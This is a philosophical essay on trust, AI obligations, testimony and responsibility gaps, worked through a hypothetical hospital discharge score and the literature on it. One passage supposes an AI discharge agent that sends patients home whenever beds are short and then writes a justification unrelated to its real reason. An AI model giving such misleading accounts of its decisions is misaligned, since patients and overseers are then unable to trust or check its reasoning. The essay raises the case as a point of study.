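Another way to keep the word "trust" is to define it less demandingly. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò call reliance without checking "simple trust". They distinguish it from reflective trust, which consists of beliefs about how trustworthy a system is, and from paradigmatic trust, which combines the two. A clinician who is too busy to look beyond the score's colour has simple trust in it. One who thinks highly of the score but still examines every patient as if it did not exist has reflective trust. One who checks less because he believes the score is trustworthy has paradigmatic trust.

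Nickel's objection that a physician with simple trust has only herself to blame is hasty, because a definition of trust can leave out obligations without implying that there are none. In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi discuss "contractual" trust, Jacovi and colleagues' term for the belief that a system will meet explicit requirements such as a stated level of accuracy. Suppose the company's documentation says that one in a hundred patients scored green dies within 30 days, but the company's own tests found that five do. The clinician can complain about the false figure even if he never thought about what he was owed, although simple trust doesn't explain his complaint.

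On this view, however, the user does carry more of the burden, because of what patients expect. Ferrario and Loi distinguish a physician's trust in an AI system from the public's trust in the physician and the system together. They accept the apparent paradox that the public can trust AI only if it trusts the users of AI not to trust the AI completely. The woman on the ward can reasonably expect the clinician to keep checking, so if he stops merely because he is busy, he is answerable to her.

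It is less clear how he could check. Ferrario and Loi mention that a physician could compare a system's diagnoses with those he would have made alone. This can reveal gross errors. But if he uses the score because it performs better than he does, he cannot tell from a disagreement which of them is wrong. He would also learn little from outcomes, because deaths among green patients are rare and happen after they have left. The hospital, however, sees thousands of discharges and can count the deaths. So if trusting means not checking, accountability for unchecked reliance should fall partly on the institution that could have checked, and not only on the clinician.

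Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a pragmatic account because he finds theories based on rational calculation or motives hard to apply to people's dealings with AI.

### Obligations without blame

In *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) describe a dilemma for anyone who wants to call AI trustworthy. If trust is only a belief about a system's performance, trustworthy AI hardly differs from reliable AI. If trust requires goodwill, applying the concept to AI looks like a category error.

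In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Simion and Kelp (2023) define trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations, and argue that AI systems have obligations because they have functions. On their account, a system is more trustworthy at a task the more strongly it is disposed to meet its obligations in that task. Whether people can call it trustworthy without qualification depends on the context, including which tasks matter to them.

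A discharge score can have obligations in the sense that a heart ought to pump blood, even though it cannot understand them. A heart that beats too irregularly to pump properly is not just unusual but malfunctioning, because it falls short of a standard that comes from what hearts are for. Nobody thinks it has done anything wrong or needs to ask whether it knew better. An "obligation" of this kind is a fact about how something should work, and a thing can breach it without being a moral agent.

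Functions have two sources, design and history. A knife has a design function because its maker intended it to cut. It also has an etiological, or historical, function because earlier knives cut things, people benefited, and this helps explain why there are still knives. The two functions usually coincide, but they can conflict. Simion and Kelp imagine a cancer-detection system whose designers left it unable to recognise the simplest tumours, or even programmed it to crash whenever it encountered one. Cancer detectors exist today partly because they find tumours, so this system is not working as it should, even though it works exactly as designed. In conflicts like this, Simion and Kelp give priority to the etiological function.

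Simion and Kelp think this gives them an advantage over Hawley's view that being trustworthy means avoiding unfulfilled commitments. If a system's commitments come from its design, the defective detector has no unfulfilled ones. Hawley can say that people take on further commitments by entering a role, and that perhaps a product does so by belonging to a kind, such as cancer detectors. But Simion and Kelp doubt that these further commitments could come from design, because individual products have design plans and general kinds do not.

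In the discharge case, suppose the company specified that the score does not account for whether anyone is at home to look after the patient. The score then meets its specification when it rates the woman green. On Simion and Kelp's view, it may still be defective as a tool for discharge decisions, and the company cannot prevent this by describing its product narrowly.

A product's history can also set the wrong standard. If hospitals keep buying discharge scores mainly because the scores free beds, then on this view freeing beds is part of the scores' purpose, and a score that gets frail patients sent home quickly is working as it should. A lack of history is also a problem, because only the designers' intentions can set the standard for a product that is the first of its kind.

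### The symposium critics

Several philosophers commented on this account in the *Asian Journal of Philosophy*, and its two authors replied. In *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) report a dilemma from J. Adam Carter about which functions produce obligations. If obligations come only from the function of representing how things are, the account cannot assess systems that do something else, such as AlphaCode, which writes computer programs. If they come from every function, YouTube's recommender system may be as trustworthy as possible while it spreads conspiracy theories, because its function is to keep people watching. Rune Nyrup raised much the same worry.

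Kelp and Simion accept that the recommender may be completely trustworthy at keeping people watching. They compare it to a trustworthy gang member who promptly kills someone when his boss orders him to. Moral norms apply to how people use and modify the recommender, and perhaps forbid using it at all, but they don't affect how trustworthy it is.

This is consistent, but it leaves most of what matters for accountability out of the idea of trustworthy AI. A ward could have a perfectly trustworthy system for emptying beds, and whether it was right to send the woman home would be a question about the managers who chose to use the system.

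Nyrup proposed that a system's obligations come from the norms that should govern the social practice it takes part in. On this view, a discharge score would be subject to some of the norms that govern clinicians. Kelp and Simion object that factory machines have also replaced people in a social practice, and that it is implausible that this makes them subject to moral norms. Their objection is stronger for a machine that tightens bolts than for a system that takes over a doctor's discretion. Even so, the system could fall short of a clinician's standards without being able to answer for it, so Nyrup's proposal would change what counts as a failure more than who is to blame.

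In *The Trustworthiness of AI*, Choi objects that a system can have a function without being obliged to fulfil it. Kelp and Simion reply that a thing ought to fulfil its function only when it is working normally in normal conditions, so a satellite navigation device that nobody installs in a car breaches no obligation by failing to guide anyone. This answers the complaint that their obligations demand too much. It does little to answer the objection that "ought" here describes a good specimen of its kind and that calling this an obligation adds nothing.

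Choi also objects that someone disposed to do more than their duty seems more trustworthy than someone who does only their duty, although both meet their obligations. Kelp and Simion answer that most theories treat such extra acts as obligatory in some sense. They deny that truly optional acts affect trustworthiness, so a nursery that gives the children a sticker at the end of the week is no more trustworthy than an equally good one that doesn't.

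Song (2023), in *Network of AI and trustworthy*, defends the goodwill theory and proposes that people trust whole networks. A network deserves this trust if its technology is reliable and its people are trustworthy. Song also objects that Simion and Kelp's account implies that AI can betray us. Simion and Kelp reply that AI can betray us if betrayal just means failing a justified normative expectation, and that if betrayal means more than that, trust may not require it. They add that people ordinarily speak of trusting a new, well-maintained car and distrusting a neighbour's old one. They also challenge Song's network proposal by pointing out that an institution can treat a group unjustly even when everyone in it means well and all its equipment is reliable.

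That objection matters in hospitals. The engineers may mean well, the score may be as accurate as promised, and the clinicians may be conscientious, but the hospital as a whole may still discharge patients too early when they live alone, because nobody has the job of asking about their homes. A patient harmed in this way would have a complaint against the hospital even if nobody acted with ill will and no part was defective.

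The condition about normal circumstances could help sort such complaints. If the score fails on the patients and data it was meant for, the fault is probably in its design or testing. If it fails because the hospital supplies laboratory results two days late, it may have breached no obligation, and the question is why the hospital ran it that way. Function-based obligations therefore help locate a failure, but the thing that has them cannot be accountable, and showing that a person is accountable takes a further argument, such as Nickel's.

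### Testimony and vouching

Sparrow and Flenady argue that machines cannot give testimony because nobody can hold them responsible. This conflicts with Nickel's appeal to norms of assertion, because if a person must vouch for every output, those norms apply to the person and not to the output.

Sparrow and Flenady take from Brandom the example of a two-year-old who walks into a room and calmly announces that the house is on fire. The child does not understand what she has said, because she sees no reason to pick up her favourite toy and run. Asserting something also means accepting what follows from it, including what one ought to do, and Sparrow and Flenady think AI outputs lack this connection to action.

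They also see a testimony gap in the debate about autonomous weapons. Handing a machine the decision to kill would be just as troubling, they say, if the machine only listed targets that soldiers then routinely attacked, because the soldiers would still be acting on a claim for which nobody had taken responsibility. A ward where clinicians routinely sign off green labels has a similar structure.

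A person who vouches for a machine cannot pass the responsibility back to it. If the daughter asks the hospital why it believed her mother was low risk, "the machine said so" is at best an excuse. To justify its belief, the hospital would have to give its grounds for relying on the machine, such as the machine's record with similar patients. It does not need to explain fully how the software works. Sparrow and Flenady think it can be enough that someone with a record of sound judgement has watched the system perform reliably over time. Whether someone can vouch depends partly on her standing among others, for instance as a member of a professional body, and the community can later withdraw its acceptance, much as judges revise earlier decisions. For this reason, they think people can only cover over the testimony gap and never close it.

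Sparrow and Flenady overstate their case when they write that a machine's outputs are worthless as evidence unless a person vouches for them. They accept that the squawk of Brandom's parrot is evidence of something red, and years of results could likewise be evidence that patients rated green tend to survive. But if nobody vouches for the rating, the clinician has no one he can ask to defend it.

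Nickel could respond by dropping the appeal to assertion and relying on function alone, but he would lose something. The doctor who never opened the notes has failed even if the diagnosis is right, whereas a correct score has not obviously failed if it is judged only as an instrument.

Simion and Kelp offer Nickel a way to keep more of the original idea. They treat telling people things as a practice whose function is to spread knowledge, and they think the practice malfunctions when people assert what they do not know. On that view, a green label based on no relevant data could fall short of the standards of telling even though the software is not a responsible speaker. Sparrow and Flenady would deny that the software is telling anyone anything, but Nickel needs only the standards to apply, since he already assigns the obligation to people. Sparrow and Flenady's argument therefore challenges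 his claim about what the score does but supports his conclusion about who is accountable.

### Systems that weigh moral reasons

Everyone discussed so far has assumed that software cannot be a moral agent. This is easy to accept for a colour-coded score, but harder for language models, which can operate other software as well as produce text, now carry out long tasks on their own, and can discuss a difficult moral case in detail. A hospital could replace its score with a model that reads the woman's notes, asks her daughter who will be at home, weighs the woman's wish to leave against the danger, and arranges the discharge.

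Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), compared AI systems with corporations, non-human entities that people already hold responsible. He set out three conditions that an agent must meet to be responsible for a choice. It must be able to make judgements about right and wrong and respond to them appropriately. It must have, or be able to get, the information it needs to assess its options. And it must control which option it takes. List tentatively concluded that an AI system could meet these conditions, and that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they work as moral agents or if someone has arranged to take on the liability.

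The imagined discharge model could easily meet the condition about information, since it has read more of the notes than the clinician has time for. It has control if the hospital lets it make the final decision. The condition about moral judgement is harder to meet. The model produces sensible moral arguments and can act in line with them, but those arguments may not be what produced its decision. A model that recommended discharge whenever beds were short, and then wrote a thoughtful paragraph about the patient's independence, would not be responding to the reasons it gave. Researchers can partly test for this, for example by changing the number of free beds and keeping the rest of the record the same.

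Sparrow and Flenady remark that ChatGPT can report that red things are coloured but cannot stop when a light turns red, or be held responsible if it fails to stop. The point about stopping is weak now that software drives cars. The point about responsibility cannot show that a model is not a moral agent, because that is the question in dispute. In their argument about testimony, they assume that it is not one.

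Sparrow and Flenady's separate argument against machine responsibility is about punishment and remorse. They say that to hold someone responsible, we must be able to imagine her feeling remorse, and ourselves feeling remorse if we blamed her unjustly. We use a person's face and tone of voice to distinguish remorse from annoyance at being caught. Machines do not have bodies that express feelings in this way, so no amount of behaviour could show that a machine felt remorse or suffered from a punishment. Sparrow and Flenady ask what it would mean to say that something resembling a filing cabinet felt remorse. They regard these as claims about how the concepts work, and they accept that the argument is controversial.

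Corporations are an obvious difficulty for Sparrow and Flenady's argument, because people blame companies and courts punish them even though a company has no face. Sparrow and Flenady could answer that a company has members who can feel ashamed of what it did and change how it behaves. A language model has no members, and the nearest equivalent is the people who built and deployed it. If blaming the model makes sense only because those people can feel the blame, then blaming the model does little to relieve them of blame.

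Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can separate. A community could therefore make an AI agent subject to sanctions without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious. They cite maritime law as a precedent. A court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the harm it caused, without anyone having to believe the ship is guilty, because shipowners are often abroad or hidden behind other companies.

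Leibo and colleagues apply the idea to an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it causes harm, there may be no person to sue, but a court could seize its funds or shut down its software. Such a sanction could compensate victims and stop further harm even if no one deserved blame. It is much less useful in the discharge case, where the hospital and the company are easy to find, and any money the court took from the model's account would have come from one of them.

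Even if a model qualified as a moral agent, its makers would not automatically be less responsible. A hospital that hires a doctor remains accountable for choosing and supervising her, although she takes on responsibilities of her own. The hospital can sometimes defend itself by showing that she ignored her training and made a bad choice that nobody could have expected. This defence is weaker for a company that builds a model, because the company shapes the model's dispositions far more thoroughly than any employer shapes a doctor's. Ryan quotes Joanna Bryson's view that assigning responsibility to an artefact for what we designed it to do would be to "deliberately disavow" our own responsibility.

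A model could still help answer for the failure by giving the woman's daughter a detailed account of why it recommended discharge, which a green label cannot do, and by producing an apology. But the daughter may also want to know whether the ward will require a nurse's visit when it discharges people who live alone, and only the hospital can commit to that.

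## The view that nobody may be responsible

Nickel, Ryan and Hatherley disagree about trust, but they all direct the complaint about the patient's death to people. Some philosophers think that certain failures leave nobody to direct it to. Matthias named this idea in 2004. His paper *The responsibility gap* argues that machines which learn while in use can do things that no human controls well enough to be responsible for. He counts someone as responsible if others can rightly expect her to explain herself, or rightly resent, blame or praise her. He mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together.

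### How an operating manual passes on control

Matthias starts with ordinary machines. If a machine works as its manufacturer specified, people hold the operator responsible for what happens, and if it doesn't, they hold the manufacturer responsible. He explains that responsibility depends on control. The operating manual tells the operator what the machine will do in normal use, so she can decide how to use it, and by switching it on she accepts responsibility. This information need not be written down. Everyone knows how candles behave, so a man who burns down his house with one is responsible for the fire. But nobody expects a candle to explode, so if it does, the manufacturer is responsible.

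Even an ordinary machine is sometimes outside anyone's control. Matthias imagines a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars by radio. The signals take 20 minutes to arrive, there is a sandstorm, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias thinks nobody is responsible and society bears the loss. He then imagines a vehicle that steers itself, storing pictures of the ground it has crossed and recording how difficult each stretch was. If this vehicle falls into a hole, the operator can say he gave no command, and the programmer can say the method was sound and the vehicle was acting on experience it had gathered on Mars.

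The general argument has five steps:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it. This requires her to know the relevant facts and to be able to choose between alternatives.
2. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine has this control and passes it to the operator through the manual.
3. A machine that keeps learning in use changes the rules it acts on. The manufacturer can no longer predict what it will do, so no manual can tell the operator.
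4. Some actions of such machines are therefore outside everyone's control.
5. So nobody is responsible for those actions.

Matthias doesn't think society can avoid the problem by giving up these machines, because tasks such as traffic control and medical diagnosis are too complicated for simpler programs. He concludes that morality and the law will have to find a way to deal with the gap.

### The lift and the lung-cancer classifier

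One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns from the traffic in an office tower. If there is a week-long conference on the 34th floor, the system should learn to keep idle lifts waiting there, and to stop when the conference ends. It learns by trial and error, so it will make mistakes. Suppose it leaves an executive stranded for half an hour, and he misses a meeting and loses a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually approach the best possible, but it could not have predicted or prevented this wait. Matthias concedes that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he considers that a separate point.

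A manufacturer that cannot predict a particular wait can still limit all waits, for example by adding a fixed rule that sends a lift to anyone who has waited five minutes. If it left that rule out, the executive who was kept waiting can reasonably complain to the manufacturer. Matthias also gives too little weight to statistics. He says that knowing 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance doesn't guarantee against errors, and so doesn't help settle who is responsible. But a company that knows the death rate among patients with a green score can decide whether that rate is acceptable and tell hospitals about it, even if it cannot predict which patients will die.

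Matthias's medical example is a program that looks for cancer cells in microscope images of lung biopsies, intended for places with no experienced pathologist, such as poor rural areas. The designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer and accepted more false alarms as a result. A false alarm is not immediately life-threatening, but it can cause the patient great expense and distress. Matthias thinks the programmer is not responsible for a false alarm if the program's limits were clear beforehand, because the programmer did the best he could by shifting the errors to the less dangerous side. He adds in a note that having an expert check every diagnosis and take responsibility for it would defeat the purpose, since anywhere with an expert available would not need the program.

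The example does not fit his argument well. The programmer chose which kind of error would be more common, so he did control something that mattered to the patient. If he does not deserve blame for the false alarm, that is because his choice was justified, not because he lacked control. He can also answer for it by telling the patient why he preferred false alarms to missed cancers.

Matthias's doubt about expert checks applies well beyond rural clinics, because an expert can be present and still be unable to check. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) describes a radiologist who thinks a tumour is malignant, while a program with a better record than his is confident that it is benign. He defers to the program and does not recommend a biopsy, and the patient dies of cancer. Without the program, he would have stood by his own judgement.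 Matthias argues more generally that people cannot supervise a machine that has better information than they do. If a hospital required a doctor to sign off every result from such a program, the requirement would provide little check on it.

### Models that stop learning before release

The third step of the argument assumes that the system keeps learning while in use, but many AI systems do not. Their developers train a model, fix its parameters (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs) and then release it. If the discharge score works this way, two patients with identical records always get the same colour, and the company can test exactly what the hospital will use. Matthias thought that programmers had already lost some control with ordinary neural networks, because nobody can read off what such a network has learned. But he recognised that people can at least test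 it once training is over, whereas they can never fully check a network that is still changing. The third step therefore fails for a simple fixed score, because the company can write a manual that lists its error rates for different groups of patients.

Lang and colleagues think opacity can create a responsibility gap even when a system does not learn while in use. They mention a Google system for breast screening that learned from 91,000 mammograms. It produced 9.4 per cent fewer false negatives than American radiologists, but nobody could say why it labelled a particular image cancerous. This opacity limits what practitioners can explain afterwards more than it limits their control, because a tester who finds that the system misses a certain type of tumour can stop doctors from using it for that type, even without knowing why it misses them.

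A language model working as an agent is a harder case. Its parameters may be as fixed as the score's, but its behaviour also depends on its instructions, the documents it reads, the results its tools return and any notes it keeps from earlier tasks. Suppose a hospital uses such a model to decide discharges and lets it keep notes. On one ward, the model records that patients' families usually cope. After a year, it sends home patients whom an identical model on another ward would keep in, although neither model's parameters have changed.

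The program of Matthias's self-steering Mars vehicle can stay the same while its store of pictures grows. His argument therefore requires only that a system's behaviour comes to depend on what it encounters after release, in ways that nobody can specify beforehand. The system's parameters don't have to change, so many agents built on fixed models meet this requirement.

How much control this removes depends on what people can still inspect and restrict. Matthias worried less about older programs with explicit rules, because people could read the rules and correct them. A model's notes are in plain English, so staff can read and correct those too, although they cannot be sure how the model will weigh them. The hospital also decides whether the model keeps notes, which tools it can use, and whether it can discharge anyone unless a nurse agrees. An article on AIhub, a website about AI research,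 warns that people who blame a failure on a system's "autonomous nature" distract from human decisions about training, permissions and deployment.

The practitioners could have predicted that a model with the power to discharge patients would sometimes discharge the wrong one, but not that it would send this woman home on this afternoon. Matthias's argument requires that people be responsible only for failures they could have predicted specifically, while critics who deny the gap think that foreseeing the general risk is often enough. *The risks of autonomous machines*, for example, argues that such harms are either blameless or deserve indirect blame, and Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, sees an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap. Gong (2025) would close the gap by assigning responsibility to people who voluntarily made a situation uncontrollable and expected to benefit from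 doing so.

### Ruling out the programmer, the commander and the machine

Sparrow (2007) uses a process of elimination in *Killer Robots* to reach a conclusion like Matthias's. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The aircraft does this for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and not because it malfunctioned or misidentified them. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks whom to charge when the aircraft does it.

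The programmers are at fault if they were negligent. But if they warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, those who deployed it accepted the risk. And if the weapon learns from experience and makes its own choices, it will make some that the programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow thinks that blaming the programmers for these would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

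The commanding officer seems a better candidate, because officers who order an artillery attack are responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts this comparison for weapons that are merely unpredictable, but he thinks it fails for a weapon that really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders influence what it does without determining it.

That leaves the machine, which Sparrow rules out because he thinks people could not make it suffer and so could not punish it. He and Flenady later made a similar argument about remorse. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that the adults commanding them do not control what they do, but do not understand enough to be responsible themselves.

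Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be wrong. He thinks a just war requires that somebody can be responsible for each death, because otherwise we treat our enemies like vermin. An army could make a rule that the officer is always held responsible, but it would then risk punishing him for something he could not control.

Sparrow's argument that the officer is not responsible depends on a difference between being unpredictable and choosing, which he admits is "somewhat mysterious". By his own standard, the discharge score leaves no gap in responsibility, because a hospital that uses it accepts a known rate of errors, much as an officer accepts that some shells will miss. His argument applies better to an AI agent that can weigh up a whole case but is not a moral agent. Even then, the comparison with child soldiers may weaken it, since many people would blame an officer for what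 the children he armed went on to do.

Sparrow also doubts that giving a human the final say solves the problem. His 2007 example is a fighter pilot who relies on software to interpret radar data and mark each object as friend or foe. Unlike the clinician with the green label, the pilot has no time to look for himself. Sparrow and Flenady later raised the same doubt about soldiers who routinely attack the targets a machine lists.

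### The wish to punish

Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), focuses more on how people will react if there is nobody to blame. He thinks gaps in punishment are harder to fill than gaps in compensation, which are fairly easy to fill because the law can compensate victims without finding anyone at fault, for instance through an insurance fund.

Danaher argues that people who suffer harm look for a culpable wrongdoer to punish, and that many philosophers think they are right to do so. As robots take on more tasks, they will cause more harm, and people will want to punish the robots or their makers. But robots lack the mental capacities that culpability requires. Their makers will often not have been reckless or grossly negligent, and Danaher thinks ordinary negligence is not enough for this kind of blame. When the makers are to blame, large teams share that blame, so each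 person's part is small compared with the harm. The result is a retribution gap, in which people want to punish someone but there is no fitting target.

To show that people have this desire, Danaher cites experiments in which participants punished those who broke a group's norms, even when they lost something by doing so. He also cites Carlsmith and Darley's finding that people who say they favour deterrence often punish according to what they think the wrongdoer deserves.

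Someone who believes in retribution could answer that there is no gap, because nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. Danaher accepts this as a matter of retributive theory, but he worries about what happens when the desire to punish goes unsatisfied. People may find a scapegoat, and companies may even design humanlike robots that attract blame. If courts cannot find anyone to punish, the public may lose confidence in the law or take matters into its own hands. He also sees an opportunity for opponents of retribution, whose proposals for reducing harm may be taken more seriously.

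Holding senior managers responsible for their robots, as officers are for their troops, might fill the gap, but Danaher warns that this can be unjust. After the Second World War, the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita was tried and executed for his troops' crimes in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes.

Danaher adapts the reasoning of Matthias and Sparrow to conclude that nobody is to blame, so he does not independently establish this. But his prediction matters for the discharge case even if somebody is to blame. A family that cannot find out who was at fault may blame the clinician because his name is on the discharge form.

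### What counts as a gap

Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, surveys attempts to define the term more precisely. Johannes Himmelreich's definition says that there is a gap if and only if three conditions hold:

1. A merely minimal agent does something. This is an agent that can act intentionally but is not a moral agent.
2. No one is responsible for what it did.
3. If a human had done the same thing, that human would be responsible for it.

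Köhler, Roughley and Sauer's definition of a gap requires two things. First, it seems fitting to hold one or more people to account for something to a certain degree. Second, either it is not fitting to hold anybody to account, or the people whom it is fitting to hold to account are each, on our everyday understanding, accountable to a different degree than seemed fitting. Da Silva notes that they present these conditions as necessary but do not clearly claim that they are sufficient.

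The definitions differ over cases where several people are slightly at fault. In 1987 a ferry sank in the English Channel and nearly 200 people drowned. The official inquiry found that the company had been extremely sloppy, but the courts could not identify anyone whose fault was serious enough to justify a penalty that matched the disaster. This is a gap under the mismatch definition, because the individual faults seem too small for what happened, but not under Himmelreich's definition if anyone was responsible for the sinking at all. Da Silva prefers the mismatch definition, partly because most of the standard examples include people who are responsible for something.

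The discharge case probably fails Himmelreich's first condition, since a program that displays a colour has no intentions. His third condition is still a useful test. Suppose a careful doctor with the same evidence would also have judged the woman to be at low risk. Nobody would blame that doctor, so it is hard to see why there would be any blame left to assign when a machine makes the same judgement. But if her notes recorded two collapses at home that month, we would blame a doctor who ignored them, and it then makes sense to ask who is responsible when the software fails to take them into account.

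The mismatch definition depends on when it "seems fitting" to hold someone to account. The daughter may feel strongly that somebody must answer for her mother's death, but people also want someone to blame when a storm destroys their home. Da Silva says that a natural disaster leaves no gap if everyone made reasonable efforts to limit the damage, because the intuition behind a gap has to be robust and plausibly also justified. Requiring justification creates a difficulty. If the daughter is justified in thinking that someone deserves blame, then presumably someone does, and there is no gap. If she is not, the harm is a misfortune, and there is again no gap.

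Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, call the concept of a responsibility gap incoherent. A defender can reply that a gap is a conflict between our good reasons to believe that a death like this calls for blame and our good reasons to believe that nobody meets the conditions for it. We can have good reasons for both beliefs even though they cannot both be true. On this reading, a gap is a sign that we should revise either our intuition or our theory of responsibility, and Da Silva lists revising the theory as a possible response.

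In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) proposes replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two others. An epistemic responsibility gap exists when it is difficult to identify who is to blame. A control misalignment is a problem with how control is distributed. Suppose someone at the hospital switched off a warning about frail patients, and the system kept no record of who did it. The daughter then faces an epistemic gap, and the remedy for future cases is better records. If the ward nurses know which patients have nobody at home but cannot stop an automatic discharge, control is misaligned, and the remedy is to let them stop it.

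These concepts are more useful to a hospital than the original one because each suggests something to fix. However, they leave out the cases that concerned Matthias, in which investigators know everything that happened and still find nobody to blame. There is no unidentified culprit in such a case, and control may have been distributed as well as anyone could have managed. Someone who adopts Veluwenkamp's terms would have to call the death a misfortune, but whether that is the right description is the point in dispute.

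### Four gaps and the move of discretion

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, also think a single concept is too crude, and they distinguish gaps by the kind of responsibility that is missing. Two of their terms include the word "accountability", but they use it to mean a duty to explain, which is closer to answerability than to blame.

| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise in the discharge case |
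|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | Everyone who contributed to the death has a good excuse |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons to one another | The clinician cannot tell the daughter why the score was green |
| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their decisions to citizens | A public hospital cannot justify the cut-off because the company chose it |
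| Active responsibility | Practitioners who recognise their duty to prevent harm and act on it | The engineers work on accuracy and never ask what happens to patients after discharge |

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci attribute the public accountability gap partly to a shift in discretion. When a public body uses AI to support its decisions, discretionary powers move towards IT experts and data analysts, who often work for private companies and whose work is harder for the public to scrutinise.

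In the discharge case, a doctor used to decide how much risk was acceptable for each patient. Now an analyst decides much of this for every patient at once when she sets the cut-off for green, and she may also do so when she chooses to count a death and a readmission as the same outcome. She may see these as technical settings. If a doctor made the same choice at the bedside, the patient could ask about it and the hospital could review it, but the patient doesn't know that the analyst exists. The same gap could arise without learning or unpredictable software, for example with a score that a nurse works out on paper, if an outside firm designed the form and kept its reasons secret.

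Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that organisations produced culpability gaps before AI did, partly through the problem of many hands. Da Silva gives the example of a three-member committee that will cut pay to fund safety measures only if a majority agrees on each of three questions. Each member answers no to a different question and so opposes the cut, but every question passes by two votes to one, and the cut goes ahead. An employee who loses money can't point to any member who wanted the cut. AI adds to this problem by making outcomes harder to predict and explain, which gives more people a legitimate excuse.

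Da Silva doubts that the four gaps belong together, because they have different causes and remedies. Software that explains its outputs might help a hospital justify its decisions in public, but there might still be nobody who deserves blame for a death. The objection is reasonable, and it also shows why the distinctions are useful, since without them a hospital that has fixed one gap might think it had fixed them all. For the daughter, the gaps in explanation may be more urgent, and they are easier to close. The hospital can require the company to disclose how it chose the cut-off, whether or not anyone was to blame for her mother's death.

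### Whether gaps are bad

Most of these writers assume gaps in responsibility are bad. Sparrow thinks the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and what that person's reasons were. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that practitioners who can always find a legitimate excuse will have less incentive to make their systems safe. Lang and colleagues point out that if a death caused by AI is just a misfortune, the victims seem to have no moral right to redress, a conclusion they say many ethicists find hard to accept. Compensation without fault would partly address this last worry, but Da Silva observes that paying victims can leave the gap in moral responsibility in place.

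*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that a gap, if there is one, need not be a problem. In later work, which Da Silva summarises, Danaher goes further and argues that some gaps are desirable. He has in mind tragic choices, where even the right action causes a harm that seems to call for a response. Suppose two patients need the last bed in intensive care. A doctor who chooses between them may do nothing wrong and still be tormented by the choice for years. According to Danaher, people can deny that such choices are tragic, accept the burden of making them, or delegate them. Each is sometimes appropriate, but a machine has the advantage of feeling no anguish. Delegation may also get people to do what they ought to do when they would otherwise avoid the choice.

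Munch, Mainz and Bjerring defend responsibility gaps on the ground that being responsible for wrongdoing is in itself bad for a person. If a machine makes a decision that a human might have got wrong, and nobody is responsible for the result, at least one person has been spared something bad. They treat this as a reason for automation that other reasons can outweigh. Their argument does not rely on tragic choices or on anguish.

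Little in either argument concerns the patient. The woman who died at home died because of a mistaken estimate, not a tragic choice, and sparing the clinician anguish or guilt did nothing for her. If the software makes as many mistakes as the clinician would have made, just as many patients die, and their families have fewer people who owe them an answer. The benefit to the clinician is real, but a hospital could provide some of it in other ways, such as by having several doctors share the hardest decisions.

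Danaher's case is stronger for the two patients and the single bed, because one patient will lose out whatever the doctor does. But a machine can make that choice only if somebody has already decided what it should aim for, such as saving the most lives or the most years of life. Whoever decides this makes the tragic choice for every pair of patients the machine later chooses between. That person may feel less anguish than the doctor would, because she will never meet the patients, but they can still ask her why she chose one aim over the other.

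## The view that blame falls on the earlier decision to delegate

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp think we should look for blame in decisions made before the machine failed, whereas people who argue for a gap look for somebody who controlled it when it failed. No engineer or manager could intervene on the afternoon when the software rated the woman green, but months before, people had decided which patients to test the score on and whether to put it on the ward's screens. In *The risks of autonomous machines* and later work, the two philosophers argue that every alleged gap is either an accident for which nobody deserves blame or a harm for which somebody deserves indirect blame because of an earlier choice.

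### Accidents and indirect blame

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that a responsibility gap exists if and only if an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, but no human can be blamed for it. Their term "artificial agent" covers organisations as well as machines.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think no case could meet both conditions, that blame is fitting and that there is nobody to blame. They argue that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and people can only have a reason to do what is possible. So if there is nobody to blame, blame is not fitting. One can doubt the principle about reasons, since a man who has lost all his money still seems to have a reason to repay his debts. Even if the principle holds, we can't tell from it which condition fails in a given case. To settle that, they rely on two observations about blame.

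One is that people move too quickly from a bad outcome to a culprit, without checking for justifications, excuses and exemptions. If even a good score was bound to be wrong about a few patients, for instance, the woman's death may be a misfortune.

The other is that blame can be indirect. A drunk driver may be too drunk to avoid a crash, but he was sober when he decided to start drinking. Philosophers call it "tracing" when they follow responsibility back from a moment when someone lacked control to an earlier moment when he had it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks add that the earlier choice can be somebody else's. A person who sabotages a car can be to blame for the crash even if he is nowhere near it. In their main example, the managers and safety officers of a factory fail to put crucial safety measures in place, and a mechanical failure injures a worker. The staff who run the machinery have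 an excuse because the safety measures were not their job, so the blame falls on the managers. The clinician could have the same sort of excuse, and the blame would then fall on the hospital or the company.

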